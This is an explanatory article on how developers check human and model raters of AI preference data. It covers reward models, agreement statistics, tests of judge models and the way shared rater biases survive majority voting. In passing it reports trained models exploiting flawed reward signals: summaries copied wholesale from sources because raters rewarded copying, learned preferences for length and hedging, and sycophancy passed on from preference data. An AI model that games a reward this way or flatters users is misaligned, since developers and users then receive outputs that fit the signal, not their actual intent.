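# Layered quality control of human and model raters in AI alignment data

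## Who checks whom when training labels are made

Layered quality control is the practice of having some raters check the work of others before a developer trains an AI model on it. Companies that build chatbots pay people, or prompt language models, to record which of several answers is better. Each recorded judgement is a label. Other people or models then repeat the judgements, correct them, or check a sample for errors. A rater is any person or model that makes a judgement at any stage, and an annotator is the rater, usually human, who gives the first label. A layer is one stage of rating, review or audit. Developers use the labels for alignment, the effort to make a model behave as its developers and users intend.

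Every layer of review costs money, and a layer removes errors only if its raters catch what earlier raters missed. That depends mainly on whether the two groups make different mistakes.

### From a preference to a trained model

The most common label in this work is a preference. An annotator reads a prompt (the user's request) and two answers, and records which answer is better. Lambert explains in *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook, that this method is used because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and because telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. Both answers may be wrong, since the label only records which one is better.

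Labels cover a tiny share of the answers a chatbot could give, so developers use them to train a reward model, a model that takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a score r(x, y). The usual training rule treats the gap between two scores as a forecast of the label:

P(annotator prefers A to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded labels as probable as possible. The developer then has the chatbot write answers, scores them with the reward model, and adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A judge model, a language model used as a rater, can replace the annotator at the start of the procedure. Developers can train judge models on human preferences too.

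The formula shows why the pattern of errors matters as much as their number. Let q be the share of labels that favour A in a large group of similar pairs where A is the better answer. The reward model fits these labels best when σ of the score gap equals q, so the gap is ln(q/(1 − q)). If annotators slip at random on 20% of the pairs, q is 0.8 and the gap is about 1.4, which is smaller than it should be but still favours A. If the slips instead cluster on one recognisable kind of pair, such as those where the better answer is the shorter one, q can fall below one half within that cluster. The gap then changes sign, and training pushes the chatbot towards the worse kind of answer. Collecting more labels from the same annotators only makes the reward model learn the wrong sign more reliably.

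*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (OpenAI, 2019) calls it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of people whose labels trained it. Annotators picked the best of four summaries. The instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, but did not tell them to penalise copying. The trained model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and annotators still preferred its summaries to the human-written references in 96% and 84% of cases, respectively. The researchers' explanation was that copying is easy to check, so annotators who looked mainly for it could work fast. Copying kept most of the summaries accurate (26 of 30 for Reddit and 29 of 30 for news, by the researchers' count), but it was not the notion of quality they had wanted.

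### Repeating, reviewing and auditing

A layer can do three different jobs. Several raters can judge the same item without seeing each other's answers, with a rule such as majority vote combining the results. A reviewer can inspect an existing label and accept, reject or change it. A reviewer's catch rate is the share of wrong labels the reviewer rejects, and the false rejection rate is the share of right labels the reviewer rejects. An auditor can check a sample of labels or reviews to estimate how often they are wrong, but an audit alone does not correct anything outside the sample. Auditors and managers often use seeded items, which have known answers and are mixed unmarked into ordinary work, or a trusted sample, which is a small set labelled by the most reliable method available.

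Companies do not use these words consistently. *Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes an annotation platform at Meta with annotators, more experienced and better-paid "auditors", and researchers who write the guidelines. Meta's auditors are reviewers in the sense used here, because they accept or reject individual annotations. They grade each annotation against a rubric, which a judge model can also do. If the score falls below a threshold that the researchers set, the annotation gets the status REDO, returns to its original annotator with feedback, and stays out of the exported data.

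A company that reviews every label without auditing any knows how many labels its reviewers rejected, but not how many wrong ones they let through.

### Random error, shared bias and the true label

A random error, such as a misread sentence or a wrong click, is unrelated to other raters' errors. A shared bias pushes several raters towards the same wrong label. It may come from a liking for long answers, a gap in the guidelines, or a false belief that most of the raters hold. Parallel repetition works well when errors are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true label, one rater's mistake carries no information about whether another rater errs. Shared bias breaks that condition, so a panel can be unanimous and wrong. Lambert lists several biases that pass easily from preference data to the finished model, including a preference for wordy answers, undue weight on an answer's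 opening words, and sycophancy, which means flattering the user or agreeing too readily. Sycophancy is hard to prevent with instructions because it reflects human habits that few labelling guidelines mention.

Both definitions assume a true label, which often exists only relative to a standard that somebody chose. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on the InstructGPT models that preceded ChatGPT, annotators put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first. If one answer helped with a harmful request and another declined, the correct label could differ between the two sets of instructions.

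Some pairs have no single true label even under fixed instructions. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) had 33 annotators from a graduate course judge 720 pairs of answers, scoring each answer from 1 to 5 and, at another time, choosing between the two directly. Their direct choice matched the preference implied by their own scores only 60% of the time, counting "no preference" as a choice. Most pairs that provoked strong disagreement in one format did not do so in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that very few items are ambiguous under all conditions, and that disagreement depends largely on how the task is put and who does it. They deliberately left "quality" undefined, so a stricter guideline might have produced more consistent answers. Even so, a label can be wrong only by a stated standard, and where that standard leaves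 both answers defensible, a reviewer who changes the label is substituting their own preference for the rater's.

### OpenAI's early pipelines

The copying episode led OpenAI to tighten its procedures, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes them in detail. The researchers compared many summaries themselves and argued over their disagreements before writing instructions. They then hired annotators through the freelancing site Upwork and two labelling firms, and gave them paid training in which some comparisons came with the researchers' choice and the reason for it. They kept only the annotators who met minimums for speed and agreement with the researchers.

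In the main work, most comparisons went to a single annotator. Between 10% and 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could compare annotators with one another. The researchers also checked the annotators' work by labelling some items themselves, and they dismissed the weakest performers. To detect drifting standards, they included the same kind of comparison in most batches and tracked whether the preference rate changed. The pipeline had no step at which a second person reviewed each ordinary label.

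In one subset of OpenAI's summarization data, annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Across the training data, annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time. Where enough labels overlapped, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, but OpenAI mostly bought one label per pair so that its budget would cover more pairs. Nobody checked the researchers, because the project defined a good summary as one they judged good. Their agreement with each other rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, but because they settled on a standard together, this isn't evidence that they reached it independently.

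More checking does not always help. Removing low-confidence labels generally made the reward model less accurate, and leaving out the annotators who agreed least with others did not improve it. Training on human labels also gave the reward model a stronger bias towards longer summaries than the humans had. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, human evaluators chose the edited version 76.4% of the time and the larger reward model only 62.6%.

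For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors. It screened them on how well they flagged sensitive text and ranked answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement with the researchers. The screened contractors then agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening for agreement with the researchers had not produced a group whose members agreed unusually well with each other. Most comparisons had only one label because of cost. The finished model tended to hedge on simple questions with clear answers. OpenAI suspected that its instructions to reward "epistemic humility" had led annotators to favour hedged answers and that the reward model had learned this preference. If so, the bias began with the researchers who wrote the instructions, and measuring annotators' agreement with them would have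 been a poor way to find it.

### Pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Collection methods are among the least public parts of AI development. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model has been released with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. But three accounts give a fair picture of current practice, and they differ most in how large a role models play.

The chipmaker Nvidia used only human annotators to label *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a set of some 40,000 pairs, each judged independently by three to five people. More than 6,400 people took part. The data vendor Scale AI managed those working on general, scientific and coding questions, and another firm, Translated, managed those working in languages other than English. Annotators could search the internet but could not use language-model tools. Nvidia then kept the three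 labels for each pair that agreed most closely, and discarded the pair if those three lay more than two points apart on the scale. The published agreement is very high, which Wang and colleagues credit partly to this filter. Such a filter removes contested questions as well as careless labels, and it cannot catch a mistake that three annotators share. Scale AI's annotators tended to give firm verdicts, while Translated's tended to hedge. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI may have trained its annotators, explicitly or implicitly, to give stronger judgements, though they also allow that easier prompts could explain the difference.

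Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, built a much larger pipeline around models. The team, at the Chinese company Skywork AI, gathered 40 million pairs already published by other groups and kept 26 million. In the first stage, language models wrote notes on each pair, covering the type of task, how contested it was and what a good answer would need. Fewer than 20 annotators, including some of the paper's authors, then used these notes to verify a small portion, producing "gold" labels. They could consult search engines and leading language models but had to make the final decision themselves. A group of judge models, shown similar gold examples, labelled a larger portion, and the pipeline merged their votes into "silver" labels. The team trained a reward model on the silver labels, tested it on the gold ones, and sent more pairs like those it got wrong for labelling, repeating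 the process for eight rounds.

The second stage covered the large majority of the data and involved no people. If the best reward model so far agreed with a pair's published label, the pair could be kept without further review, and judge models decided the rest. A further filter used a second reward model, trained only on human-verified labels, and kept a pair only when that model and at least one other automatic check agreed with the published label. People therefore checked only a small fraction of the data, which was used to check the reward models that then checked tens of millions of labels.

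Human curation improved the reward model, and it helped more when annotators had machine assistance. In a test on one round of the first stage, filtering by judge models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which may be noise, while human curation raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers added 0.4 points, while annotators with the notes and tools added 3.2.

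That assistance makes another result hard to interpret. Liu and colleagues relabelled the gold set by several methods and counted how many of the new labels matched the originals.

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Judge models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without model tools | 81% | 76% |
| Judge models guided by human labels | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold examples retrieved | 93% | 84% |

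Guided models matched the gold labels more often than unaided people did, but some of those matches may be shared errors. The annotators who made the gold labels could consult GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, all of which were also on the panel of judge models. For many objective pairs, a model had already marked the answers correct or incorrect before the annotator read them. An error common to those models could therefore appear in both the gold label and the new label, and the percentages would count it as a success. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the discarded pairs were not wrong, and that they lacked the budget to verify the discarded pairs whose labels they had reversed and reused.

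Scale AI sells labels to leading laboratories, so it has a commercial interest in describing its own process favorably. Scale (2026) says that AI agents, in a system called Archie, check every annotation against the project's rules, while human experts handle edge cases and set the standards. Other agents look for signs that a contributor has pasted in a language model's answer. Before deployment, Archie must match expert human reviewers on a set of checks. This guards against an unreliable machine reviewer, but a system tuned to match the experts will tend to miss the same errors they do. Scale also reports that laboratories accept 97% of its data on the first pass. Acceptance depends on what the customer's own inspection can detect, so this figure doesn't measure how many labels are right. Scale doesn't publish how often Archie catches bad annotations or rejects good ones, which models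 it uses, or what share of tasks a human expert sees.

A meta-judge is a model that evaluates the judgements of a judge model. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) describes how it receives the prompt, the answers and the judge's evaluation, then validates, criticises or corrects that evaluation. It acts as a reviewer when its verdict changes which labels are kept, and as an auditor when the developer uses it only to estimate the judge's error rate. The paper lists biases shared by the models as an unsolved problem. This problem is plain in one training scheme it surveys, where a single model writes the answers, judges them and then judges its own judgements.

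### A running example

A simple hypothetical case helps compare these arrangements. A developer has 10,000 pairs of answers, and a written guideline gives each pair one true label. One annotator labels each pair, and the annotators get 20% of them wrong (a round number chosen for convenience). The developer now has 8,000 right labels and 2,000 wrong ones but doesn't know which are which.

The 2,000 errors might be scattered at random, or they might be mostly in pairs where the shorter answer is better, because the annotators favor longer answers. The developer can buy a second and third set of labels, pay a reviewer to check all 10,000, or pay an auditor to examine a few hundred. The value of each option depends on which pattern the errors follow and whether the new raters also favor longer answers.

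## What agreement between raters measures

The developer in the running example has 2,000 wrong labels and can't tell which they are. A cheap first check is to have a second annotator label the same pairs and count how often the two labels match. Researchers commonly report such counts as evidence of quality because counting matches requires no answer key. But labels can also match because both annotators made the same mistake, and the count doesn't distinguish these matches from correct ones.

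### Percentage agreement, kappa and alpha

Suppose answer A is better in half of the 10,000 pairs and answer B in the other half. Two annotators each get 80% of the pairs right, and their mistakes are independent. On average, their labels would fall like this:

| | Annotator 2 chooses A | Annotator 2 chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 chooses A | 3,400 | 1,600 |
| Annotator 1 chooses B | 1,600 | 3,400 |

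Percentage agreement, written p_o, is the share of items on which the two labels match. Here it is 6,800 out of 10,000, or 68%.

Two people who chose at random would also agree on half of these pairs. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

p_e is the agreement expected by chance, calculated by multiplying the two annotators' rates of using each label and adding the products. Each annotator chooses A half the time and B half the time, so p_e = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and κ = (0.68 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.36. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less.

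Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average difference between two labels on the same item, and D_e is the average difference between two labels drawn at random from the whole pool. For labels with no order, the difference is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. In the table D_o is 0.32. The pool holds 10,000 As and 10,000 Bs, so D_e is almost exactly 0.5 and alpha is also 0.36.

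Alpha works with any number of raters, with missing labels, and with ordered scales, where confusing a 1 with a 5 counts as a larger disagreement than confusing a 4 with a 5. Kappa needs separate versions for some of these cases, with weighted kappa for two raters using an ordered scale and Fleiss's kappa for larger groups.

### From agreement to accuracy

Of the 6,800 matching labels in the table, 6,400 are pairs that both annotators got right and 400 are pairs that both got wrong. If two raters have the same accuracy a, make independent mistakes, and work on a balanced two-option task, then

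p_o = a² + (1 − a)² and κ = (2a − 1)²

A developer who knew that these conditions held could work backwards from a kappa of 0.36 to an accuracy of 80%.

Now suppose both annotators favour longer answers and get the same 2,000 pairs wrong. Every label matches, so agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. The formula would give an accuracy of 100%, but the annotators are still right only 80% of the time. Nothing in the labels distinguishes this case from one in which both annotators are perfect.

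Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because when two raters differ on a two-option question that has one true answer, exactly one of them is wrong. If they differ on a share d of the items, their average accuracy cannot be higher than 1 − d/2. At 68% agreement, that limit is 84%. The annotators in OpenAI's summarization project agreed with each other 72% of the time, so their average accuracy can't have been higher than 86% against any single set of true labels. If their mistakes were independent, their average accuracy would be about 83%. If they shared many mistakes, it could be far lower, because agreement puts no useful lower limit on accuracy.

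### When one label dominates

Kappa can be low even when agreement is high, which is sometimes called the kappa paradox. Suppose two raters flag harmful answers, each is right 90% of the time on both harmful and harmless answers, and their mistakes are independent. They agree on 82% of answers, whatever share of the answers is harmful. If half are harmful, the agreement expected by chance (p_e) is 0.5 and kappa is 0.64.

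If only 5% of answers are harmful, each rater flags 14% of all answers, made up of 4.5% that are harmful and 9.5% that are false alarms. Two raters who each flagged 14% at random would agree on about 76% of the answers (0.14² + 0.86²). Kappa falls to (0.82 − 0.76) / (1 − 0.76), or 0.25, although neither rater has become less accurate.

The lower figure reflects a real problem with the flags. When harm is this rare, only about a third of each rater's flags are correct, so a developer who acted on single flags would mostly be acting on false alarms. The 82% does not show this. However, kappas from two datasets with different mixes of labels can differ because of the mixes rather than the raters. It helps to report each label's frequency alongside either figure.

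### Reliability, validity and legitimate disagreement

Agreement measures reliability, the extent to which repeating the labelling would give the same labels. Validity is the extent to which the labels record what the developer wanted to know. The labels that favoured OpenAI's copied summaries were reliable but not valid.

Raters can agree strongly without measuring answer quality well, as a study by Dsouza and Kovatchev shows. They had small language models of up to 8 billion parameters label pairs of answers by perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a model, and counted the less surprising answer as the preferred one. Weighted kappas between models were above 0.8 in all but one pairing (0.75), compared with 0.43 between two people on the same scale. But the models agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. Some of the paired models were two versions of the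 same system, which makes their agreement even less surprising. The models' labels consistently reflected which text was more predictable, which is only loosely related to which answer is better.

Low agreement also has more than one possible cause, since annotators may be careless or the item may support more than one answer. The best-known attempt to separate these causes is ChaosNLI, a dataset with 100 new labels for each of 4,645 items, which Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) present in *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference*. For about two thirds of the items, workers read a short context and a statement, then decided whether the statement was definitely correct, definitely incorrect, or neither. The researchers took these items from two older datasets, SNLI and MNLI, choosing ones where only three of the original five annotators had backed the majority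 label. The remaining third asked which of two events better explained how a story ended.

Because Nie and colleagues wanted to study disagreement, they screened out careless workers using items with a clear answer rather than by how often workers disagreed with others. To find these items, they collected 50 labels each for a separate group of items and kept those on which more than 95% of people gave the same answer. A worker had to get five of these right to enter and then pass a short training round. After that, one item in ten was a hidden check, and the system blocked anyone who fell below 75% accuracy on the checks or missed four in a row. For the SNLI and MNLI items, about 40% of applicants failed the entry test. Workers who stayed reached about 92% accuracy on the clear items.

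With 100 labels, the majority changed on 25% of the SNLI items and 32% of the MNLI items already known to be contested, or about 4% and 5% of the full datasets. Two published examples show that a changed label can mean different things. One item describes a woman on a bench wearing headphones and pairs it with the statement that she is listening to music. Three of the original five annotators called the statement correct, but 93 of the 100 new ones chose "neither". Workers who err on 8% of clear items would be expected to produce about seven other labels, so this item may well have one right answer that the first panel missed. The other item describes a person gliding with a huge parachute and pairs it with the statement that the person is falling to safety. The new labels split 50 to 50 between "correct" and "neither". Errors can't explain that split among workers who had passed those checks,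 and more labels would only measure it more precisely.

Changing the headphones label would correct an error, but changing the parachute label would only replace one defensible reading with another. The two changes would look the same in a log of corrections. Disagreement between raters also affects model evaluation. The language models of 2020 were nearly perfect on items where people agreed and barely better than guessing where people split. On the split items, a model's measured accuracy depended largely on which reading the original panel had happened to favour.

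### Agreement on preferences

Raters usually show modest agreement when choosing between chatbot answers. Three studies report their measurements in enough detail to compare. Dsouza and Kovatchev collected their own labels. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2025) analysed expert labels from MT-Bench, where raters compare conversations with two different models. Omar, Dror and colleagues (*AltRA-Test*, 2026) measured agreement in 20 datasets, including the preference set MultiPref.

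| Source | Items and raters | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Dsouza and Kovatchev | 720 pairs of answers; two students per pair, from a group of 33; ties allowed | 59%; weighted kappa 0.40 |
| Calderon and colleagues | 120 comparisons from MT-Bench; three experts, about two per comparison; three options | 66%; Fleiss's kappa 0.49 |
| Omar and colleagues | 300 items from MultiPref; three human labels drawn per item | alpha 0.28 |

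The tasks, options and raters all differ, so the table doesn't show that the experts were better than the students. Agreement on other kinds of output can be much lower. Omar and colleagues found alphas of 0.12 for generated images, 0.04 for video and 0.01 for speech in preference datasets. ChaosNLI also had a low alpha, 0.28, though many of its items were selected for disagreement.

Measured agreement also depends a good deal on how a study counts it. Dsouza and Kovatchev's 59% requires both students to give the same verdict. If a "no preference" from either student counts as compatible with any verdict, the same labels yield 81%. When Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the pairs with the widest disagreement, about 13% of the total, strict agreement rose to 67% and weighted kappa rose from 0.40 to 0.64, without any change to the labels. Nvidia's filter raised agreement in HelpSteer3-Preference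 in the same way.

### Testing a judge model against people

Developers usually validate a judge model by checking how often it matches human labels. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues, 2025) did this for 11 models on 20 datasets and found that the results varied widely with the property judged and the expertise of the human judges. A match rate of 68%, for example, is hard to interpret alone because people don't match each other perfectly either. Researchers therefore compare it with the rate at which two people agree, often called the human ceiling.

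A judge model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other, so it is misleading to call the human agreement rate a "ceiling". If 70% of people prefer answer A, two people picked at random agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a judge that always chooses A agrees with a random person 70% of the time. In the running example with independent mistakes, the annotators match each other on 68% of pairs, and a flawless judge would match each of them on 80%. A judge model can therefore beat the human rate by being less erratic than one person, without having better judgement than people have collectively.

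The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues proposed, turns this comparison into a decision about whether a model may replace a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and, by their estimate, 50 to 100 items in most cases. The procedure sets aside one annotator at a time and scores both that person and the model on how well they match the remaining annotators, item by item. Let ρ_f be the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the person, and ρ_h the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count towards both. The model beats that annotator if a statistical test supports

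ρ_f > ρ_h − ε

The allowance ε reflects the model's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for expert annotators, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. After a correction for multiple tests, the model passes if it beats at least half of the annotators.

The allowance ε lets a model pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Its value also decides many results. In an analysis of four models, nearly all passed on nearly every dataset once ε exceeded 0.3, and nearly all failed below 0.05. At the recommended values, at least one of the six models in the study passed on nine of ten datasets, given a suitable prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset about choosing between chatbot conversations. GPT-4o matched the experts' majority label there 68% of the time, slightly above the 66% at which experts matched each other, and still failed. MT-Bench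 had only about two experts per comparison, so removing one usually left a single person as the reference. The test therefore had little evidence, and failing it is only a weak sign that GPT-4o was a worse judge than the experts.

The scoring in this test doesn't correct for chance. In SummEval, a set of rated summaries, 89% of human annotators' scores for factual consistency were 5 out of 5. Mistral's small open model also gave mostly fives and passed on that criterion, while the other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and did much worse. Yet across the whole dataset, Mistral's scores correlated with people's at just 0.12. Calderon and colleagues consider it a strength that their method registers similarity in how often each score occurs, and they offer a version that gives rare scores more weight. Still, a judge that gave every summary a 5 without reading it would match a random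 annotator on 89% of these items.

Omar and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, built a successor test that uses Krippendorff's alpha. It replaces one of three human labels on each item with the model's label and recomputes alpha. The model passes if, across repeated random resamples of the data, the new alpha reliably falls no more than 0.1 × (1 − α) below the human alpha, α. This margin is 10% of the human disagreement. On MultiPref, where the human alpha is 0.28, the mixed panel's alpha would have to stay above roughly 0.21. The test doesn't require the same people to label every item, so it suits preference data, where many annotators each contribute a few judgements.

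Omar and colleagues ran the test on 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset with one standard prompt, and in 95 with the best prompt for each. Success depended mainly on the task. In 49 of the 71 passes, alpha rose when the model replaced a person, which they take to suggest that the model is a better choice than another annotator from the same pool. That follows if the model is less noisy than the human annotators, but not if it mostly repeats the bias they already share.

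Both tests become unreliable when the annotators are poor. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a model look good by comparing it with weak annotators, and they ask researchers to publish human agreement with every result. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a model that answered at random began to pass the test once human alpha fell below 0.1, so they recommend using it only where alpha is at least 0.2.

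A pooled result can also hide a minority's view. DICES-350 is a set of chatbot conversations rated for safety by people whose age, education, gender and race were recorded. Four models passed the new test against the whole pool. When Omar and colleagues required a pass in each of 13 demographic groups, only one model passed, and the other three failed among Latinx raters. The agreement figures can't show whether those raters are applying the guideline correctly and seeing harms that others miss, or whether the guideline leaves the matter open. In the first case, a label that follows the majority is wrong, and in the second, it is one of several defensible answers.

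A model's agreement with people on one task doesn't show that it will do well on another. *JuICE* (2026), a benchmark of cultural and linguistic mistakes in chatbot answers, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort mistakes into categories. On 191 of them, the model's kappa with a person was 0.56, close to the 0.59 between two people. But when the same model had to find the mistakes itself, it caught 55% of them, and only 46% of the passages it flagged counted as mistakes. The reference included a mistake only if every human validator accepted it, so some of the false alarms may have been passages that validators disagreed about. Even so, the model's agreement with people on sorting would have been a poor guide to how well it finds mistakes.

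### When the human reference is wrong

All these comparisons treat people's shared judgement as the standard. The annotators in the earlier example, who favour longer answers and make identical mistakes, agree with each other on every pair. A flawless judge would agree with them on only 80% of pairs and fail both tests at the recommended settings, while a judge model that had learned the same bias would agree with them on every pair and pass.

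Omar and colleagues acknowledge that their test cannot detect errors that the model shares with its human annotators. They checked it on CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs with known labels, where the average annotator is 94% accurate. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when people are mostly right, but little evidence that it works for long answers on technical subjects, where the annotators may all miss the same flaw.

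A gap between people and a model doesn't reveal who is at fault. Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, describe a model's underlying score for an answer as

Z_model = β Z_human + γ · X

Here Z_human is the score that people's preferences imply, and X lists features such as the answer's length or tone. If the entry of γ for length is positive, the model favours long answers more than people do. The model may overrate length, or people may underrate it. If both overrate it equally, the entry is zero and the analysis doesn't detect the bias. Maia Polo and colleagues point out that removing a preference that people and models share can make the model agree with people less. They accept leaving shared biases in place because they aim to match human preferences, but this is harder to accept for a developer who wants correct labels.

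Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* that human labels are too unstable to serve as a gold standard. They asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 questions, and gave each pair of answers to two different people in opposite orders. The two verdicts were inconsistent for 14.5% of pairs in an easy set and 33.2% in a hard one. The best judge model they tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave inconsistent verdicts on 7.2% of easy pairs and 25.0% of hard ones when the order changed.

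These figures don't show that the model was the better judge. The human figure compares two people, while the model's compares a model with itself, so only the human figure includes differences of opinion. The hard set also consisted of answers written by a single model, many of which may have been about equally good. And a judge that always chose the longer answer would never contradict itself. However, Feng and colleagues found that, across 13 models, the more consistent judges on their test tended to be more accurate on RewardBench 2, a benchmark with known preferred answers. The correlation between inconsistency and error rate was 0.89. This result is more useful for identifying erratic judges than for checking whether the consistent ones share a bias.

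### Auditors need checking too

The same measures apply when an auditor examines a reviewer's decisions. Silva and colleagues observe that researchers rarely check judge models' verdicts except by comparing them with human labels, and that much of this work ignores the biases in those labels. An auditor, whether a person or a meta-judge, can have the same weaknesses.

A developer can measure auditors' reliability by having two of them judge some of the same items separately. Suppose they differ on 15% of those items. If each item has one right answer, the earlier argument implies that the auditors are wrong on at least 7.5% of them on average. If these auditors estimated the reviewers' error rate at 5%, that estimate would be lower than their own average error rate.

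Agreement between auditors and reviewers also needs a correction for chance, because reviewers accept most labels. Two people who each accepted 95% of labels at random would agree on 90.5% of them.

Suppose the developer in the running example hires a reviewer for all 10,000 labels, and an auditor then examines 400 of the reviewer's decisions. About 80 of the 400 labels are wrong. The reviewer, who also likes long answers, rejected 20 of the wrong labels and accepted the other 60, a catch rate of 25%, and rejected none of the right ones. An auditor with the same taste endorses all 400 decisions, so agreement is 100% and kappa is 1. An auditor who made no mistakes would object to the 60 missed errors, so agreement would be 85% and kappa 0.35. If the developer chose auditors by how well they agreed with the reviewer, it would choose the one who missed the same 60 errors.

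## How shared mistakes shrink a panel of raters

The developer with 2,000 wrong labels among 10,000 pairs could buy several more labels for each pair and keep the majority verdict. Developers who use judge models often build panels from several companies' models, hoping the models will make different mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The usual argument for majority voting is the jury theorem, which goes back to an essay by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. It has three premises. Each question has one right answer out of two, each voter is right with a probability p above one half, and the voters' errors are conditionally independent. A majority of k voters (k odd) is then right with probability

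P(majority right) = Σ C(k, m) p^m (1 − p)^(k − m), summed over every m greater than k/2

C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m voters out of k. The probability approaches 1 as k grows. At p = 0.8, three annotators would cut the developer's 2,000 errors to 1,040, and nine would cut them to 196.

Adding raters can't settle a question with two defensible answers, such as the parachute item in ChaosNLI. If raters do worse than chance on a two-choice question, adding more of them makes the majority less accurate. When each rater is independently right 40% of the time, a majority vote of three is right 35% of the time and a majority vote of nine only 27%.

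Independence is the hardest assumption to satisfy. Suppose the annotators are right 90% of the time on 8,000 of the pairs, but only 40% of the time on the other 2,000, where the better answer is the shorter one. Their overall accuracy is still 80%, and their errors are independent within each group. But if one annotator gets a pair wrong, that pair is more likely to be one of the 2,000 hard ones, so the next annotator is more likely to get it wrong too. The table shows how many of the 10,000 majority labels would be wrong.

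| Annotators per pair | Independent errors | Errors clustered on one kind of pair | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 3 | 1,040 | 1,520 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 579 | 1,434 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 196 | 1,474 | 2,000 |

When errors cluster on the same pairs, going from five annotators to nine makes the labels slightly worse. A very large panel would get the 8,000 ordinary pairs right and nearly all of the other 2,000 wrong, which brings the number of errors back to about 2,000.

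### The effective number of raters

The statistician Leslie Kish devised a formula for surveys that also puts a number on the loss from correlated errors. Give each rater a record with a 1 for every wrong label and a 0 for every right one, and let φ be the average correlation between two raters' records. For two raters who each err on a share e of the items,

φ = (share both get wrong − e²) / (e(1 − e))

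In the clustered case above, two annotators are both wrong on 8% of pairs, so φ = (0.08 − 0.04) / 0.16 = 0.25. Averaging k such records gives a variance of e(1 − e)(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k, while n independent records would give e(1 − e)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of raters:

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured an average correlation (φ) of 0.391 among nine judge models. The formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective raters. Doubling the panel to 18 judges with the same correlation would raise this only to 2.35, and adding more such judges could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Halving the correlation among the original nine would raise the effective number to 3.5.

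The effective number measures how much the average of the raters' errors varies, so a developer can't simply put it into the jury theorem. In the clustered example, nine annotators count as exactly three effective raters, but they leave 1,474 errors, while three independent annotators would leave 1,040. The results differ because φ is an average over all pairs, while errors remain where most annotators are wrong together.

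### When biases cancel

Some biases do disappear when a developer averages scores. Suppose a short answer deserves 7 points out of 10 and a long one deserves 6.5. One judge adds a point for length and gives the long answer 7.5, while another subtracts a point and gives it 5.5. Their average is 6.5, so the short answer rightly wins. If ten judges all add a point, the average stays at 7.5 and the long answer wins, and a thousand such judges would give the same result. More generally, if judge j gives

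score = quality + b_j × length + noise

then a larger panel shrinks independent noise but leaves the average of the b_j in place.

Judges' errors cancel less well when a panel counts votes than when it averages scores. If two judges add a point to the long answer and one subtracts a point, the answer averages 6.83 and loses, but it wins a vote two to one.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) measured the direction of such biases in five models from 2024 and 2025. Each model compared 50 answers with padded versions of them, and plain prose with the same content in markdown (headings, lists and bold type). A score of +1 means the model always chose the longer or formatted version, and −1 means it always chose the other one.

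| Judge | Longer version | Longer version, after step-by-step reasoning | Formatted version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.72 |
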